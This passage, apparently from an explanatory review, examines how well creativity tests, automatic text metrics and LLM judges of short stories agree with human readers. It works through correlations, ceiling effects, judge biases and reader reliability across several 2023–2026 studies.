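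Among the 171 participants, semantic distance agreed almost perfectly with human ratings of the ideas, but its correlation with a combined measure of creative hobbies and achievements was only about half as strong, at 0.21 compared with 0.43 for the human ratings. Among the 142, the correlations were 0.03 for semantic distance and 0.16 for the human ratings, and neither was statistically significant.

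Schapiro and colleagues cite two meta-analyses that found correlations of only 0.17 and 0.22 between divergent thinking and creative achievement. A correlation of 0.2 means the test accounts for 4% of the variation in achievement between people. If both measures followed bell curves, someone in the top half on the test would have about a 56% chance of being in the top half for achievement, compared with 50% if the two were unrelated. The test can be useful for studying large groups, but it is a poor basis for choosing which child gets a place on an art course.

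Defenders of these tests can reply that we shouldn't expect a three-minute task to predict a career, which also depends on training, money and luck. Most achievement data also come from self-report questionnaires, and errors in those reports would lower the correlation. The evidence for the Divergent Association Task is more indirect. If the task were related to achievement only through the Alternate Uses Task, its correlation with achievement would be between 0.32 × 0.17 = 0.05 and 0.51 × 0.22 = 0.11.

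### What a model's score predicts

Creativity tests that work well in people might not work in language models, and Singla and colleagues warn that tests designed for humans "are not yet validated measures" for models. Schapiro and colleagues tried to validate several of these tests by giving them to 55 models and comparing the scores with the models' results on seven creativity benchmarks. Better models tend to do better at everything, so the researchers also checked whether each creativity test could predict the part of the benchmark results that MMLU-Pro, a test of general knowledge and reasoning, did not. The table shows the correlations for the Divergent Association Task.

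| Benchmark | What it measures | Correlation | After allowing for general ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | Writing, by users' preferences | 0.49 | 0.39 |
| EQ-Bench | Writing, by an LLM judge | 0.76 | 0.53 |
| Mazur | Short stories, by several LLM judges | 0.61 | 0.68 |
| Hivemind | Variety of a model's answers | 0.30 | −0.01 |
| NoveltyBench | Variety and quality of answers | 0.06 | 0.08 |

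All the correlations with writing are statistically significant, and they are the best evidence that a model's high score is meaningful. The Remote Associates Test, which asks for one word that goes with three others (such as "cheese" for "cottage", "swiss" and "cake"), also correlated with writing, but mostly because it measured general ability. Some of the benchmarks covered fewer than 25 of the models, so the figures are uncertain. Two of the three writing benchmarks also rely on LLM judges, which may not agree with readers.

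Bellemare-Pepin and colleagues had the three models that scored highest in their main comparison write film synopses and haikus. GPT-4 beat GPT-3.5 on an automatic measure of how far apart in meaning the words in a text are, but human-written texts scored higher than both. That measure is only a rough guide to what readers think. In one experiment in *Divergent semantic integration (DSI)*, it had a correlation of 0.35 with raters' scores for 133 students' stories. None of these studies tested an image generator, so they don't show whether a model that is good at naming unrelated words would also make more original pictures.

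The table shows no sign that the test predicts variety across a model's answers, even though the task is to name words that are as different as possible. Each list is diverse, but a model's lists resemble one another. GPT-5.4, the top scorer, included "quasar" in 39 of its 40 answers, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 included "justice" in all 40.

Schapiro and colleagues found the same split when they compared five models before and after instruction tuning, the training that teaches a model to follow requests. The average score rose from 77.4 to 81.4, while the number of different words a model used across its 40 answers fell from 296 to 97, out of a possible 400.

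## Short stories: automatic scores against human readers

A short story gives raters more to judge than a proposed use for a brick, which is only a few words long and offers little besides the idea. Stories run to hundreds of words, and readers may care about the plot, the voice or the ending. Researchers score stories with formulas that compare a text with other text, or by asking language models to judge them. In August 2026, Tutone and colleagues compared both kinds of score with the opinions of human readers.

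### Two hundred stories and 115 readers

Half of their 200 stories came from WritingPrompts, a collection of stories that Reddit users wrote in response to one another's prompts. The language models Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5.2, Mistral Large 3 and DeepSeek-V3.2 wrote 20 stories each for the other half, using a different hundred prompts from the same collection.

The 115 readers included professors, students and people who worked outside universities. About 91% were native speakers of Italian, and almost half were 45 or older. They read randomly chosen stories on a web page, without the authors' names, and rated each story from 1 to 5 on 11 dimensions: overall creativity, novelty, originality, surprise, value, usefulness, effectiveness, elaboration, fluency, flexibility and authenticity. Readers could stop whenever they liked. They gave 441 sets of ratings, or about 2.2 per story.

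Readers gave the human stories an average of 3.16 for creativity and the machine stories 3.27, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The differences were larger for elaboration (3.54 for the machine stories and 3.17 for the human ones, p = 0.005) and authenticity (3.50 and 3.27, p = 0.025). With 11 comparisons, the Bonferroni correction lowers the significance threshold to 0.0045, so neither result is significant after correction.

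Translation may have narrowed the gap between the two groups. Readers could choose English or Italian, and Gemini 3 Pro translated the human stories into Italian. The machine translation may have hidden some of the authors' style.

### Borrowed phrases and repeated sentence patterns

Tutone and colleagues calculated seven automatic metrics for each story. The Creativity Index measures how much of a text someone could piece together from phrases that already exist on the web. It starts from a quantity called L-uniqueness:

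U(L) = (words that belong to no shared phrase of L or more words) / (all words)

A shared phrase is one that also occurs word for word in a reference collection, here about 1.4 trillion tokens of text. The index is the sum of U(L) for L from 5 to 12.

The sentence "Once upon a time there was a gardener who planted clocks and watered them every evening with a small jug" has 20 words. Suppose its longest phrases that also occur on the web are "once upon a time there was a gardener" (eight words) and "and watered them every evening" (five words).

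| L | Words in a shared phrase | U(L) |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 13 | 0.35 |
| 6, 7 and 8 | 8 | 0.60 each |
| 9 to 12 | 0 | 1.00 each |

The index is 0.35 + 1.80 + 4.00 = 6.15 out of a possible 8, an average of 0.77. The planted clocks, the one odd idea in the sentence, raise the score only because nobody has used those words together. An equally odd idea described in common phrases would score lower, and a stale plot told in unusual wording would score higher.

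The index had a correlation of 0.07 with readers' creativity ratings and at most 0.11 with any other dimension. With 200 stories the margin of error is about ±0.14, so the true correlation is weak at best. The human stories may have been at a disadvantage because Reddit users had already published them online. Some may be in the reference collection, and a story included in full would score zero.

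Syntactic templates are repeated sentence patterns. A program replaces each word with its part of speech, so that "the old gardener watered the clocks" becomes determiner, adjective, noun, verb, determiner, noun. It then looks for sequences that recur, and calculates three scores:

- The template rate is the share of words that fall inside a common template.
- Templates per token is the average number of templates that cover a word, since templates can overlap.
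- The compression ratio is the size of the sequence of tags divided by its size after a program such as gzip has compressed it. Compression removes repetition, so 6,000 bytes that shrink to 1,000 give a ratio of 6.

Higher values mean more repetition on all three. The compression ratio had the strongest positive correlation of any metric with any dimension, 0.29 with elaboration. So readers found stories with more repetitive grammar slightly more elaborate. Length may explain part of this, because longer texts usually compress better and have more room for detail.

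The other metrics were a count of different words adjusted for length, the average distance between the embeddings of a story's sentences, and perplexity. Most of their correlations with readers' ratings lay between −0.2 and 0.2. Perplexity correlated at −0.23 with effectiveness, so readers slightly preferred stories that a language model could predict more easily.

### The same metrics on plots, inventions and research

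Lu and colleagues had already tested four of these methods on three kinds of text, each divided into a "creative" and an "uncreative" set. For the last column, a language model scored several aspects of each text. Its scale differed between kinds of text, so its scores are comparable only within each pair of rows.

| Texts | Creativity Index | Perplexity | Texts with a common template | Judge's score |
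|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plots by people | 0.72 | 7.0 | 77% | 2.69 |
| Plots by language models | 0.53 | 7.4 | 97% | 2.02 |
| Unconventional solutions to practical problems | 0.76 | 14.0 | 39% | 3.02 |
| Conventional solutions | 0.75 | 14.1 | 32% | 2.60 |
| Research papers that a conference accepted | 0.71 | 8.6 | 55% | 2.84 |
| Rejected papers | 0.71 | 8.5 | 63% | 2.85 |

The Creativity Index separated the two sets of plots, but not the two sets of solutions or papers. Perplexity did not separate the sets in any domain, because their scores overlapped heavily. The template measure gave the reverse of the expected result for solutions, as the unconventional ones used common patterns more often.

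Even the success with plots is hard to interpret. Lu and colleagues labelled every human plot creative and every machine plot uncreative, because earlier work had found machine narratives less varied and worse paced. A metric could therefore do well just by recognising machine text. The templates did detect a habit of the models, which repeatedly marked a twist with phrases such as "life takes a turn when she". But Tutone and colleagues' readers, who did not know who wrote the stories, did not rate the machine stories as less creative.

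The index also depends on which phrase lengths, L, it covers. With one reference collection, the gap between human and machine plots was 0.22 when Lu and colleagues used only L = 5, and 0.09 when they averaged over L from 5 to 11. The gap narrows because long phrases hardly ever match, so each extra value of L adds a 1 to the average for almost any text. The clocks sentence, for example, averages 0.52 for L from 5 to 7 and 0.74 for L from 5 to 11.

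### A judge that gives nearly everything full marks

Tutone and colleagues also had Llama 3.3 70B Instruct, an open model from Meta, rate every story on the same 11 dimensions. They requested each rating separately, so that a good mark for fluency would not influence the mark for originality, and repeated the process three times.

| Dimension | Readers: human stories | Readers: machine stories | Judge: human stories | Judge: machine stories | Agreement on human stories (Kendall's τ) |
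|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Creativity | 3.16 | 3.27 | 4.90 | 5.00 | 0.23 |
| Elaboration | 3.17 | 3.54 | 4.86 | 5.00 | 0.31 |
| Surprise | 3.20 | 3.07 | 4.77 | 4.90 | 0.01 |

Elaboration had the highest agreement of the 11 dimensions. Surprise had almost none, so a judge's score of 5 for surprise did not indicate whether readers would be surprised.

The last column covers only human stories because the judge gave all 100 machine stories a 5 for creativity, as it did on five other dimensions, so its scores can't rank them. For the human stories, suppose that 90 got a 5 and ten got a 4, which also averages 4.90. The judge then orders only 10 × 90 = 900 of the 4,950 possible pairs, or 18%, and leaves the rest tied. Because of this ceiling effect, an editor who wanted the ten best stories would get a list of 90.

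The instructions to give a 5 for "clear, strong, unambiguous evidence for the aspect" probably contributed. Almost any competent story contains clear evidence of imagination, so the judge may have been scoring whether a story showed creativity rather than how much.

The judge's and the readers' creativity scores also seem to have measured different things. Readers' creativity ratings correlated with all ten other dimensions, most strongly with novelty, originality, surprise, value, effectiveness and authenticity. The judge's creativity scores correlated most with elaboration and did not correlate with surprise or usefulness.

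A judge can also be too harsh. Lu and colleagues counted a plot as creative if their judge, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, gave it at least 4 out of 5 for both logic and originality. Three of the 150 human plots passed and none of the machine plots did, so the judge correctly classified plots as human or machine 51% of the time, which Lu and colleagues describe as close to random guessing. However, the average score was 2.69 for human plots and 2.02 for machine plots. If the scores follow bell curves with the reported spreads of 0.76 and 0.55, a random human plot outscores a random machine plot about 76% of the time. The judge's scores therefore separated the two groups to some extent, but the cutoff hid most of the difference.

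Its answers still contradicted each other on about 20% of solutions when the question changed from "is the solution conventional?" to "is the solution unconventional?", and its judgements of the same text were consistent across three runs only 40% of the time.

### Why a judge might prefer machine prose

Tutone and colleagues call their judge's higher marks for machine stories a self-preference bias. But the judge was a Meta model, and none of the five models that wrote the stories came from Meta. The judge may instead have favored a style that most language models share, or text that it could easily predict. When the researchers calculated perplexity with the judge's network, stories with lower perplexity tended to score higher on all 11 dimensions, even surprise.

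Training a model to be an assistant makes its writing more predictable, so it might also make the model favor predictable writing when it acts as a judge. *Is the Judge Its Twin?* (Nik Khah and Bahreini, 2026) tested this on two families of small open models, OLMo-2 and Zephyr, whose developers published a copy after each stage of training. Every copy wrote stories for ten prompts and judged pairs of stories written by the other family.

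As expected, the trained copies wrote more predictable stories, which were 7% to 9% less surprising per token for OLMo-2 and 24% to 25% less for Zephyr, as measured by a model from the other family. But when the judges were asked which of two stories was better, no trained judge's preference for the more predictable one grew by as much as one percentage point. Ten prompts are too few to rule out an increase of 2.7 points on an average pair. Training did make the judges more sensitive to a story's length and to which story came first.

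Before trusting a judge, Nik Khah and Bahreini checked that it chose a story over the same words in random order at least 80% of the time. When the question was which was more creative, both untrained models passed, but every trained copy failed, and one chose the scrambled words 87% of the time. When the question was which story was better, all of them passed. Perhaps training had led these judges to treat "creative" as "unusual", whether or not the story made sense. The models are small, so a larger judge may not fail in this way, but the test is easy to run on any judge.

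A preference for machine stories is not universal either, since Claude 3.7 Sonnet gave human plots the higher scores in Lu and colleagues' comparison.

### Fourteen questions from professional writers

The question "How creative is this story?" leaves a lot to the judge's discretion, so *Art or Artifice?* (2023), by Tuhin Chakrabarty and colleagues, replaced it with 14 yes-or-no questions called the Torrance Test of Creative Writing. Eight people who taught or practised writing suggested measures under the same four headings as the older Torrance tests. The questions include whether the ending feels earned, whether the story's turns are both surprising and appropriate, and whether the story avoids clichés. A story's score is the number of questions it passes.

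The researchers took 12 stories from *The New Yorker* and summarised each plot in a sentence. GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Claude 1.3 each wrote a story from every summary and expanded it to about the length of the original. Ten other experts, including lecturers and literary agents, then answered the questions without knowing how each story was produced. Three experts read each group of four stories.

| Author | Share of tests passed |
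|---|---|
| *New Yorker* writers | 84.7% |
| Claude 1.3 | 30.0% |
| GPT-4 | 27.9% |
| GPT-3.5 | 8.7% |

The experts agreed only moderately on individual questions, where Fleiss's kappa averaged 0.41 and ranged from 0.27 to 0.66. Their total scores agreed much better, with a correlation of 0.69. Adding up 14 answers lets some of the disagreements cancel out, so Chakrabarty and colleagues recommend using the questions only as a full set.

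They then gave the same questions to the three language models and compared the answers with the experts' majority, using Cohen's kappa:

κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

The average κ was 0.016 for GPT-3.5, 0.035 for GPT-4 and −0.006 for Claude. A ceiling effect can produce values near 0 here too. If experts pass 40% of stories and a judge passes every story, the two agree 40% of the time, which is the agreement expected by chance, so κ is 0.

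The models in this study and their pass rates are long out of date. Tutone and colleagues' readers rated stories by much newer models as highly as human ones, but the human stories came from Reddit users instead of *New Yorker* authors, and most of the readers were ordinary readers instead of experts. We therefore can't tell from that comparison how much of the change is due to better models.

*Narrative Theory-Driven LLM Methods for Automatic Story Generation and Understanding* (2026), a survey, argues that the judges' near-zero agreement with the experts needs context because the experts agreed only moderately with each other. This explains part of the result, but a judge as good as one more expert would still have scored well above zero.

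Chakrabarty and colleagues acknowledge that the test reflects a taste for literary fiction. A story told from a single viewpoint can lose a point for lacking diverse perspectives, and a play that withholds a resolution can lose one for its ending. Expert reading also costs about $20 and takes about half an hour per story.

### What a simple count can measure

Modarres, Tourajmehr and colleagues (2026), in *CLIN*, examined each quality separately in a different kind of writing, short Persian literary texts that are often only a sentence long. Five people and seven language models rated the same 200 texts, half by human authors and half by GPT-3.5, on six qualities. The table gives the average Spearman correlation between a model's ratings and the people's.

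| Quality | Human texts | Machine texts |
|---|---|---|
| Originality | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Fluency | 0.30 | 0.36 |
| Elaboration | 0.35 | 0.33 |
| Overall creativity | 0.34 | 0.20 |
| Emotion | 0.20 | 0.09 |
| Attractiveness | 0.07 | 0.07 |

The judges matched human readers better on originality, fluency and elaboration, for which the researchers had structured definitions, than on emotion and attractiveness. They also did worse on overall creativity for machine texts, but for human texts they did about as well on creativity as on elaboration.

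Modarres and colleagues tried more complicated procedures, but none reliably beat the best single judge. They gave the judges examples with human scores, combined the votes of three models, and had three models debate and revise their marks. The wording of the questions mattered more. When the researchers paraphrased the question about fluency, the same judge's new scores correlated with its old ones at only 0.33.

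The number of different words in a text, leaving out common ones such as "the", correlated more strongly with people's ratings of elaboration (0.67) than the best judge's scores did. In texts this short, that number roughly measures length.

Tutone and colleagues' judge also came closest to readers on elaboration, but elaboration is a poor guide to creativity. In the Persian ratings, it had the lowest correlation with overall creativity of any quality (0.25, compared with 0.58 for originality). If word count were related to creativity only through elaboration, its correlation with creativity would be about 0.67 × 0.25 = 0.17.

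### Adding constraints until quality falls

In *CS4*, Atmakuru, Nainani and colleagues (2024) assessed creativity indirectly, without asking anyone to rate it. They were concerned that a model could produce an impressive story by retelling one from its training data, which outsiders usually cannot search. A request for a story about a dragon leaves many stories to borrow from, but adding love and the sea leaves fewer, and a request with 39 requirements may leave none.

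1. The researchers collected 100 story ideas. GPT-4 wrote 39 constraints for each, either from the idea alone or by extracting them from a human story, which guarantees that a story can satisfy them all.
2. GPT-4 wrote a basic story for each idea without seeing the constraints.
3. The model under test rewrote the basic story in about 500 words to satisfy the first 7, 15, 23, 31 or 39 constraints.
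4. GPT-3.5 checked each constraint and scored the story's coherence.

The benchmark combines the two results into a quality score for n constraints, and measures how far the score falls:

QUC(n) = coherence × share of constraints satisfied

RCS = QUC(7) − QUC(39)

A story with a coherence of 0.8 that satisfies 60% of its constraints scores 0.48. A smaller fall in this score is supposed to indicate a more creative model.

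Atmakuru and colleagues also ran into the ceiling effect, since GPT-3.5 often gave the highest mark for coherence. They solved it by showing the judge two stories in random order, the one to be scored and a fixed baseline written under 23 constraints. Comparing the two leads the judge to use more of the scale.

The table shows results for constraints extracted from human stories. The scores for 7 constraints follow from the other two published figures.

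| Model | QUC(7) | QUC(39) | Fall | Share of score kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-7B Instruct | 0.63 | 0.48 | 0.15 | 76% |
| Mistral-7B | 0.70 | 0.47 | 0.23 | 67% |
| LLaMA-2-7B | 0.67 | 0.37 | 0.29 | 56% |
| OLMo-7B, base | 0.38 | 0.20 | 0.18 | 52% |
| OLMo-7B, after supervised fine-tuning | 0.55 | 0.33 | 0.22 | 60% |
| OLMo-7B, after preference training | 0.71 | 0.37 | 0.34 | 52% |

Gemma does best by both measures. The base version of OLMo has the second-smallest fall, but only because it started so low, and it keeps just 52% of its score. A model that wrote equally bad stories at every level would have a perfect RCS of 0, so the fall means little without the scores.

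Preference training raised OLMo's score from 0.55 to 0.71 with 7 constraints, but only from 0.33 to 0.37 with 39. Atmakuru and colleagues take this as support for their hypothesis that such training helps a model select good stories from its training data but does little to help it compose new ones. However, they did not compare the stories with the training data, and there are simpler explanations. Fitting 39 constraints into 500 words leaves about 13 words for each, and small models may lose track of long lists of instructions whether or not they are creative. The trained version of OLMo also wrote stories with a median length of 843 words, well over the limit, which gave it more room to satisfy constraints.

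CS4 therefore measures controllability more directly than creativity, much as GenEval 2 does when it adds atoms to a prompt. Atmakuru and colleagues concede that a model with original ideas would get a low score if it followed instructions badly. They did not have human writers attempt the task, so it is unclear how steeply a person's stories would decline.

### Judges that agree better with people

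Choosing between stories suits an automatic judge better than scoring them one at a time, because the judge can't give every story full marks. *LitBench* (Fein, Russo and colleagues, 2025) contains 2,480 pairs of Reddit stories with people's preferences. The best off-the-shelf judge, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, chose the preferred story 73% of the time, against 50% by chance. Reward models trained on another 43,827 pairs reached 78%.

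Xia, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *StoryAlign*, set a harder task: picking the best of four stories, where chance is 25%. GPT-4o did best among existing judges, at 66.3%. The researchers' own model, trained on about 100,000 pairs, reached 75.0% overall and 78.8% on cases that depended mainly on creativity. Several existing reward models scored below chance, the lowest at 14.9%, so they must have rewarded something that the chosen stories lacked. Xia and colleagues found that existing reward models tended to score machine stories above human ones.

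The labels in this benchmark, however, come partly from language models. Four models scored the stories and voted for the best one, and people then checked the result. People ranked the stories themselves only when the models strongly disagreed. A judge can therefore do well partly by matching the preferences of other language models. For about 30,000 pairs in the training data, the researchers assumed that a human story was better than a machine's rewrite of it, and they checked this assumption on only 20 examples. A model could learn from such pairs to detect machine text without learning much about quality.

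Tan, Choy and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Creativity Evaluation of Language Models Across Open-Ended Tasks*, used three cooperating judges that examine the problem, the solution and the criterion. Each judge saves its comments as notes and retrieves only the relevant ones, which uses 63% fewer tokens than rereading the whole discussion. They report that the judges were about as accurate as individual human annotators. But their criteria for stories were coherence, realism and whether the plot connected a given opening to a given ending, none of which requires originality.

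They measured variety separately with semantic entropy. A model writes ten possible next steps, a program groups those that mean the same thing, and the entropy of the groups shows how varied the model's ideas are. On 50 practical problems, this measure matched human judgments of which model had the broader range of ideas with a kappa of 0.56, compared with 0.49 for cosine similarity.

Automatic judges agree most closely with people on concrete features. *Improving Diversity in LLM Short Story Generation* (2026) checked a judge on 100 stories for prompt adherence, completeness, genre, style, tone and stray comments by the model about its own writing. The judge agreed with people 89.9% of the time, compared with 91.6% agreement among people.

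The narrative survey adds that automatic judges rank story-writing systems well, but their scores for single stories correlate only moderately to weakly with human ratings. Averaging over many stories helps with ranking systems because it removes random errors, but it doesn't remove a consistent preference for machine prose or for length, so rankings that include human authors are less reliable.

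### How far readers agree with one another

Readers' own consistency limits how well a metric can match them. In *Spoiler Alert* (2026), pairs of annotators giving yes-or-no verdicts on story endings had a kappa of 0.395, while the judge's average kappa with one annotator was 0.257. When the researchers kept only the 423 cases where the two annotators agreed, the judge's kappa rose to 0.362, and they describe the judge as essentially indistinguishable from another human. This is too generous, because they removed the hard cases for the judge but not for the annotators, so the fair comparison is between 0.257 and 0.395.

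| What people judged | People with people | Judge with people |
|---|---|---|
| Concrete features, such as genre | 91.6% | 89.9% |
| Story endings, yes or no | κ = 0.40 | κ = 0.26 |
| The 14 Torrance questions (judges from 2023) | κ = 0.41 | κ = −0.01 to 0.04 |

The survey describes a five-part scale for a story's psychological depth on which people agreed fairly well, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.72 (1 is perfect agreement). Language models' ratings correlated with people's at an average of 0.51 on that scale, and at 0.68 for empathy.

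Agreement also depends on who is reading. *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (2025) collected 10,920 comparisons between human and machine writing from 28 readers with graduate training in writing and 516 general readers with a college education. When the models worked from prompts alone, the trained readers favoured the human text on quality by odds of nearly eight to one, while the general readers chose the machine text in 50% to 62% of trials, depending on the model. The trained readers also agreed with one another more about quality (kappa of 0.41) than the general readers did (0.08). A metric that matched the trained readers would therefore often contradict the general readers, so its designers have to choose which group it should follow.

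An average over more readers is more reliable. If kappa is treated roughly as the reliability of one reader, an average needs about six trained readers or 46 general ones to reach a reliability of 0.8, by the Spearman–Brown formula. Tutone and colleagues had 2.2 readers per story, mostly from outside the field.

Even a perfect metric's correlation with the readers' ratings would therefore have been well below 1 in their study. *Retell, Reward, Repeat* (2026) cites earlier work in which the average of three annotators had a reliability of 0.40 across six story criteria. By the same formula, the reliability would be 0.18 for one annotator and about 0.33 for 2.2 annotators. A metric that matched every story's true rating would have a correlation of about √0.33 = 0.57 with the readers' averages.

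The Creativity Index, at 0.07, is far below that. The judge's result on human stories looks better than it first seemed, because for normally distributed data a Kendall's τ of 0.23 corresponds to an ordinary correlation of about 0.35, more than half of 0.57. Its τ of 0.01 for surprise stays close to zero under any such conversion.
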